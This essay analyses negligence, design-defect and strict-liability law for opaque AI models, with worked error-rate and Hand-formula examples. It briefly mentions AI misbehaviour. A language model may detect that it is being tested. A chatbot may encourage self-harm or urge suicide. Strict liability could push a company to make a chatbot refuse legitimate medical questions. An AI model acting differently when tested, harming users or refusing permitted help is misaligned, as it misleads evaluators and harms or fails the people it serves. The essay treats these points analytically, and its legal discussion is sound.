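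An attribution graph shows how such features influence one another and the output while the model answers a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues report that earlier circuits made of autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Attribution graphs can be much cleaner, and they work on commercial models. But they don't fully explain how the model chooses which earlier words to use, and researchers usually have to draw a new graph for each prompt. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. A lawyer usually has to explain the model's answer to one particular prompt, and can't switch to another if the graph is unclear.

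Researchers test such explanations by interfering with the model. If a circuit produces a behavior, the behavior should persist when they freeze everything else and mostly disappear when they remove the circuit. The circuits in the sparse models passed both tests. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. To check an explanation in which only the type of quotation mark matters, researchers can replace the relevant activity with activity from any other text that has the same type of mark. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. Gao and colleagues think some version of this test is necessary for full confidence, and they consider their own tests imperfect.

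Rudin's more basic objection is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, 10% of them are wrong, and nobody knows which. She also shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with highlights on the areas that influenced a network. The highlights for the label "Siberian husky" look nearly the same as those for "transverse flute".

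A company could build one of these methods into its product, for instance as an alarm that sounds when a feature linked to deception becomes active. That would be an alternative design of sorts, though more useful for catching known problems than for ruling out unknown ones. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when anyone can download the weights.

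### When the less accurate model is safer

A readable model can be less accurate at first and still do less harm, if its engineers find and fix more of its errors. Let e be the error rate and d the share of errors that they find and fix. The remaining error is

e(1 − d).

Consider an invented example. A company sells hospitals a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses. It could have used either of two models.

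| Model | Error rate (e) | Found and fixed (d) | Remaining error | Errors per 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.40% | 10% | 0.36% | 360 |
| Readable | 0.50% | 40% | 0.30% | 300 |

The readable model starts with 100 more errors per 100,000 prescriptions and ends with 60 fewer. But this result depends on d. If the engineers fix only 20% of the readable model's errors, 400 remain and the opaque model is safer. The two models are equally safe at 28%, because 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36. The company could also reduce the opaque model's errors to 300 by testing it thoroughly enough to raise its d from 10% to 25%. And if the engineers never look at the readable model's graphs, d may be the same for both models, in which case the opaque model is always safer.

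The required d rises quickly as the accuracy gap grows. On the TabArena figures, EBM makes about 20% more errors than the leading opaque model. If engineers fix 10% of the opaque model's errors, they need to fix only 25% of EBM's to match it. Under the same assumption, they would need to fix 80% of the errors made by the pedestrian detector that misses 4.5% of people instead of 1%.

The benchmarks measure e, not d. The evidence about d consists mostly of stories, such as the bad data in New York and the diluted brackets, and some stories favor the other side. Rudin cites researchers who found that their network for reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the machine and not the disease. She says that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but the researchers noticed it in a model that nobody had designed to be readable. An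 expert could estimate d by planting 50 known faults in each model and counting how many a team of engineers finds in a month.

The formula also assumes that every error is equally harmful and that repairs cause no new errors. Repairs are easier to control in an additive model than in a neural network because an engineer can correct one curve and see exactly which scores change.

Even with a good figure for d, the patient would have to show that the readable model would have caught her overdose. A lower overall error rate wouldn't prove this, because the two models make different mistakes. If the hospital kept the record, her expert can test it by running the readable model on her prescription. If the readable model, before any repairs, also misses the overdose, she would have to show that the engineers would have found that particular fault. If the readable model catches the overdose but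 makes more errors overall, the company will argue that her preferred design would have injured somebody else.

### Cheaper changes that leave the model opaque

The company could also have made the opaque model safer without making it readable, for example by setting a confidence threshold below which the program passes cases to a pharmacist. Suppose it passes on the 2,000 least certain prescriptions in every 100,000. Those prescriptions include 120 of the 360 remaining errors, and the pharmacist corrects 90 of them. That leaves 270 errors, fewer than with the readable model. The checks take 100 hours at three minutes each.

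The patient's lawyer can reply that a readable model could also have a threshold, so the fair comparison is between two programs that both have one. Networks also sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers, and no threshold will catch those errors.

A decision log records each prescription, the model's output and what the pharmacist did. It can increase d, though it doesn't prevent the first overdose. If 30 of the pharmacist's 90 corrections involve children, the engineers know to check the model's outputs for children, even though they can't interpret the model itself.

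A human override lets a nurse or doctor reject the program's decision, but it works only if they have time to act and some reason to doubt the program. In the experiment with biased advice on chest X-rays, clinicians often followed that advice, so an override button may add little unless the program also gives them something to check.

The company could also put fixed limits around the model. Lerch gives the example of a car that may never exceed a set speed, whatever its network has learned, and notes that German law requires self-driving cars to bring themselves to a safe state if continuing would break a traffic rule. In the hospital, a programmer could set a maximum dose for each drug. This limit would not catch a dose that is only slightly too high. But if the patient received ten times the normal amount, the limit would be a much easier alternative design to prove than a readable model,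 because her expert would only have to show that the dose was over the maximum.

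## Should due care require interpretability?

A company whose program can prescribe ten times the normal dose was probably careless not to set a maximum, whatever kind of model it used. It is harder to say whether the company was also careless to build the program around a model nobody can interpret. Lawyers for injured people have begun to argue that choosing such a model is careless, or something close to that.

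### The plaintiffs' theory in five premises

Frank Ramos, who defends companies in such cases, thinks the theory has "real teeth". As he describes it for CLM, nobody can monitor, audit or correct a product that can't explain its decisions, so the product is unreasonably dangerous, and its maker should have built in some way of explaining them. To win a case, this argument needs five premises:

1. Nobody can explain why the product made its decisions.
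2. If nobody can explain a product's decisions, nobody can monitor, audit or correct it.
3. A product that nobody can monitor, audit or correct is unreasonably dangerous.
4. The maker could have sold a product that explains its decisions, at a reasonable cost and without making it more dangerous in other ways.
5. If the maker had done so, the injury would not have happened.

Premise 1 is true of most large networks, but premise 2 is too strong. Engineers can monitor a pedestrian detector by counting how often its labels change, audit it with staged crossings, and correct it, less reliably, by retraining. The lawyer could argue instead that opacity makes these tasks harder and so leaves more faults in place. That is plausible, but the remaining danger might be small, so premise 3 would need separate evidence. McCarter & English leaves open whether a deep network is inherently dangerous by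 design, and suggests that exhaustive testing, monitoring and safety controls may be enough to compensate.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the product. A lender can often find an interpretable model that works well enough, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't. Ramos suggests two other designs, a log of each decision and a human override, but adding an override to a car doesn't make its model interpretable. If a jury decides that the car should have had an override, the defect is the missing override, not the opacity.

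Ramos leaves out premise 5. He writes that the injured person doesn't have to prove that the harmful decision was wrong, only that the lack of explanations made the whole system unreasonably dangerous. Proving this might establish a defect, but she would still have to prove that the defect injured her.

A plaintiff who struggles to prove causation might be helped by Zuchowicz v. United States, a 1998 appeals court decision. A naval hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess had caused the disease, because a normal dose might also have caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial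 Intelligence* (2026), expects courts to be similarly lenient about causation when an AI developer has clearly been careless.

The victim's relatives in Tempe could argue that an unreadable classifier makes undetected faults more likely, and that an undetected fault killed her. But in Zuchowicz the government had admitted that the double dose was negligent. Uber would not admit that using its classifier was negligent, so the relatives would first have to show that a careful company would have used a different one. Their argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. If they can prove it, Calabresi's rule may help them with premise 5.

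A plaintiff who sues for negligence instead of a design defect usually still has to show that a feasible alternative design existed. Drug and Device Law Blog's *On Alternative Design, Take Two* (2017), written from the defense side, reports that courts required this for negligence claims in numerous drug and device cases. One exception is Lance v. Wyeth (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a model, but would need evidence that the model is that harmful, and its opacity is not such evidence.

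### Arguments for a duty

Makers choose the architecture of their models. A carmaker that picks one large network over a modular design has also decided how much its engineers can learn after a crash. It can foresee this when it chooses, and the people on the road have no say in the choice.

The choice also affects how well liability serves its purpose of making products safer. A company that loses a case over a wrong label may pay the damages and keep selling a network with the same fault, because it can't find the fault.

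Liability can discourage a maker from investigating its product. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that investigates its product's risks creates evidence against itself. That evidence may help prove causation or show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Suppose a chatbot company discovers a feature inside its model that makes the chatbot encourage self-harm. The next plaintiff's lawyer will want to show that discovery to the jury. If the law required companies to look, they would also risk liability for not looking. This seems the most persuasive reason for a duty, though it supports a duty to examine models more than a duty to sell only interpretable ones.

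A related argument is that a maker should not benefit when its own design destroys evidence. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool with no witnesses. The hotel had no lifeguard and had not put up the warning sign that the law required for pools without one. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A lawyer could compare an opaque model to the unguarded pool, but the hotel's evidence was missing because the hotel had broken a safety law. A company that uses an opaque model has broken no such law unless a court first decides that it owed people a readable one. The comparison works better for a company that kept no log, since a log, like a lifeguard, is easy to provide.

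Due care could still require interpretability even if, as makers may also reply, everybody in their industry uses opaque models. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radios would have warned the crews of the weather, but the tugs' owner had not supplied working sets, and only one company on the coast did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs unseaworthy anyway. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

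The Hooper case suits this argument well because a radio only gives a tug's captain information, and the court still counted its absence as a fault. But Hand also stressed that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. An additive model for loans arguably meets that description, while a language model that costs at least 100 times as much to run does not. A contributor to Lawfare similarly argues that an AI developer can't excuse its practices by showing that the rest of the industry is also behind, but doesn't have to adopt research that isn't yet well established in practice.

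### When professionals need reasons

A model's users may need explanations even if its maker has no duty to provide them. Under German law, a doctor may use a new method if its advantages over the usual one outweigh its disadvantages for the patient, and American law is similar. An opaque model can pass this test if it is accurate enough. If a readable model is just as accurate, a careful doctor should choose it because it makes errors easier to catch.

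If the readable model is less accurate, the choice depends on whether the doctor could spot a mistake without seeing the model's reasons. A radiologist who can see a broken wrist on the X-ray doesn't need those reasons, so the more accurate model is better. But in 2018 researchers reported a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans more than six years, on average, before doctors made the final diagnosis. A doctor has little to check such a prediction against, and may not be able to tell whether the network has detected something new or made an error.

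There is a good case that doctors should be considered negligent for not using a model only if there is consistent proof that it outperforms them, its cost is reasonable, and it can fit into their work. Fitting it into their work normally requires some explanation, since doctors must be able to disagree with the model for medical reasons. Doctors would therefore sometimes be allowed to use an opaque model but rarely be required to. An exception might be a model that almost never misses a disease, if the hospital sends disagreements between doctors and the model to a panel of specialists.

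The same reasoning applies to managers who use a model to value a company before buying it. German and American law protect managers from liability for bad business decisions if they informed themselves properly first. A manager who can't tell the board why the model recommends a purchase may lose that protection.

These duties fall on doctors and managers, so they don't make an opaque product defective. They could still influence makers, because a hospital that fears malpractice claims has a reason to buy a model its doctors can interpret.

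### Drugs, drivers and other objections

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but not a known mechanism. One could argue that software should be held to the same standard, but engineers can sometimes choose a model that is easier to understand, whereas the maker of lithium has no such alternative. Drug companies must also test their products on people in controlled trials before selling them. The molecule then stays the same, while a software company may replace its model several times a year. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good defense of an opaque model that has been through a comparable trial, such as the eye-disease program IDx-DR, but a much weaker defense of a chatbot that only its maker judged ready.

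Human drivers are opaque too. Ramakrishnan points out that when somebody sues an employer for negligently hiring or supervising a worker, the court considers evidence such as accident rates and training, and doesn't need to understand the worker's brain. It can judge a carmaker the same way. This shows that a trial is possible without an explanation, but not that explanations are useless. A driving test can be short because the examiner knows roughly how people see. A driver who recognizes pedestrians on a crosswalk will also recognize a woman pushing a bicycle, if he is looking. Uber's software recognized pedestrians but failed to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle. A network's blind spot also endangers more people than one driver's does, because it is in every car that uses the network.

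Explanations may also be wrong and give false comfort. If the law demanded them, companies might produce plausible ones that had little to do with how the model worked. A court could respond by requiring the company to test its explanations, as a lender can test the reasons it gives applicants. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that explanations have significant limits in fields such as medicine, law and financial advice, and that people should instead be able to challenge a decision. That would help someone whose loan application a bank has refused, but it wouldn't protect a pedestrian from being hit by a self-driving car.

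Another worry is that a duty to use interpretable models would keep safer products off the market. Ramos would tell a jury that a simple, interpretable model that misses a tumor is not a reasonable alternative to a complex one that finds it. He is right if those are the facts, so a sensible duty would apply only when an interpretable model is about as safe. The evidence on accuracy suggests that this is common for loan decisions and rare for image analysis.

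Courts could still favor one technique and discourage better ones. Dickinson (2026) warns in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature regulation can lock in early designs and protect established companies, and argues that general tort law can handle new technology without special rules. A duty of due care is part of general tort law, so it fits his view better than a statute about neural networks would. But a precedent that required one method of reading networks could do the same damage as a premature statute.

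Nobody has a good measure of when a model is interpretable enough. Ashley Deeks argued in the Columbia Law Review in 2019 that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic outcomes, but they would still have to decide which explanations to accept. A practical question would be whether engineers using established methods could have found the fault before the accident. Courts ask similar questions about bridges and boilers, with the help of experts. For advanced AI models, though, impartial experts may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent organizations that test models. Some of these people probably still own shares in those companies, and the organizations depend on the companies for access to their models.

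### Hand's formula at low and high stakes

Fifteen years after the Hooper case, Hand wrote a formula that could help to decide when a readable model is worth its cost. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He reasoned that an owner is careless for omitting a precaution if

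B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Few precautions prevent every accident. If a precaution only reduces the probability from P₀ to P₁, the comparison becomes

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Imagine a spam filter with a million users. Each year it hides 10,000 important emails, at an average loss of $20, or $200,000 in total. A readable filter would cost the company another $500,000 a year and would prevent 30% of the losses, which is worth $60,000. The company isn't careless if it keeps the opaque filter. (In reality, a simple filter that looks for words such as "FREE" can do about as well as a complicated one. If so, B may be close to zero and the company might as well use it.)

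Now suppose a program controls the gas boilers in a million homes. Each year it fails to shut off ten leaks, and each leads to an explosion that causes $5 million of harm, for a total of $50 million. A readable program again costs an extra $500,000 a year. If it lets engineers find enough faults to prevent two of the ten explosions, it prevents $10 million of harm, 20 times its extra cost. By Hand's formula, the company is careless not to use it. The readable program would break even if it prevented 1% of the harm.

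But suppose the company could also install a separate gas sensor with its own valve, which would cost $3 million a year and prevent nine of the ten explosions. It should do so. The expected harm would then be only $5 million a year, and a readable program that prevents a fifth of that would save $1 million. That is still more than the program's $500,000 cost, but the margin is small enough that the two sides' experts could dispute it. A readable program therefore looks much more valuable when the company has neglected other precautions. And if the readable program were slightly worse at detecting leaks and caused more explosions than it prevented, the formula would not require it even if it were free.

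These numbers are invented, and real ones may not exist. Hand himself complained in a later case that statistics on the probability of an accident are never available. Opacity makes this worse because engineers can't estimate P by reading the model. They can measure it in tests if failures are common enough, but that works less well for a language model that may detect that it is being tested. Still, the formula gives both sides something definite to argue about. The plaintiff has to say how many accidents a readable model would prevent, which the plaintiffs' theory leaves out.

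### Strict liability

Another approach is strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that it isn't. If a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent, he says, the company didn't omit any reasonable precaution, so a negligence claim fails.

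Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide how readable a model should be. A company that pays for every accident will choose a readable model if this saves more in damages than it costs. This is an advantage because the company knows more about its models than any judge does.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing an unpredictable model can itself be negligent. He cites an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which a judge said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict. The companies argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. Juries would probably dislike a defense based on unpredictability.

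Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay for all the harm from a product, although other people enjoy much of the benefit. If a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the company would owe damages even if the chatbot is better than most doctors, so the company might make it refuse such questions. Similarly, fear of liability has probably driven some vaccine makers out of the market. Weil would use public subsidies to reward AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the company would still save money each time the chatbot refused a risky question.

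Strict liability also works badly if an accident could cost more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected loss | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
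| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic program is the cheapest for it. The comprehensive program is by far the best for society as a whole, because going from advanced to comprehensive costs $150 million and reduces the expected harm by $800 million.

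Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here because a careful company can escape liability altogether, but his own figures only partly support this. If courts accept the advanced program as due care, the company will choose it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic one. But if courts insist on the comprehensive program, the company would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Neither rule produces the best result, which supports his broader conclusion that someone must check dangerous models before an accident.

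He also proposes a compromise in which a jury could find the developer negligent, without further evidence of carelessness, if its model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, such as urging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful, but the injured person would not have to explain the model. Like the malfunction doctrine, the proposal would help less with ordinary errors, such as a slightly excessive dose.

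### Logs, tests and design decisions

A duty to keep logs and run tests would be easier to enforce than a duty to make models interpretable. A court can find out whether a company recorded its model's inputs and whether it tested the model on people pushing bicycles. Ramos advises companies to log every decision with its inputs and confidence level, have engineers review the logs regularly, and investigate when performance changes. He thinks a company with two years of good monitoring data would have a far stronger defense than a company with none. Monitoring matters most for models that keep learning after sale, because they can develop faults they did not have when they were sold.

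He also advises having a doctor review every recommendation from a diagnostic program, and adds that oversight "does not eliminate liability; it distributes it". But a doctor who can't see why the program recommended something may do little to prevent errors while still sharing the blame for them.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest using an AI system's observable safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were. For a boiler, a court would look for the gas sensor and the valve. The court wouldn't have to read the weights, but it would also need the test results, because a feature may be present and not work.

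*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, Ohio State Law Journal, 2024) urges courts to look at how a system came to be a black box. Computer scientists divide complicated systems into parts and define each part by its inputs and outputs, so that the people working on one part can ignore the inside of the others. The article argues that these divisions contain assumptions about who is responsible for what, and that a court that doesn't examine the divisions accepts those assumptions without noticing.

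In Uber's car, for example, the software that labeled objects and the software that predicted their paths could both have done what their designers specified while the car as a whole lost track of the woman, because a rule discarded an object's history when its label changed. A court could ask who decided to connect the parts this way, whether anyone had considered what would happen if labels changed often, and what the engineers knew at the time. It could get answers to all of these questions without an explanation of why the software chose any particular label.

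According to Selbst and colleagues, courts already examine how a technology was designed in product liability and some copyright cases, but often don't when the technology seems incidental to the dispute. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. The court did not examine how the program's makers had designed it.

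Under this approach, a court would examine the decision to use an unreadable model. Ramos tells companies to record why they chose a deep network over a decision tree and which explanation features they rejected. If a lender's records show that it rejected an equally accurate readable model because its engineers preferred the newer technique, a jury could reasonably call that careless. If a carmaker's records show that it tried a readable pedestrian detector that missed four times as many people, it was right to use the unreadable one. If the records show that nobody tried a readable model, the jury can ask whether a careful company would have.

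On interpretability, due care should at present require little more than that a maker compare readable models with opaque ones when workable readable ones exist, use a readable one when Hand's formula favors it, and otherwise examine the opaque model with whatever established methods can find dangerous faults. The effort required should depend on how much harm the product could do.

Records can mislead. A company that expects a lawsuit may write them to persuade a jury, and Ramos also advises companies to identify early which documents they can legally withhold. A small company may make a good choice and never write down why. Proof that a decision was careless doesn't prove that a different one would have prevented the injury.
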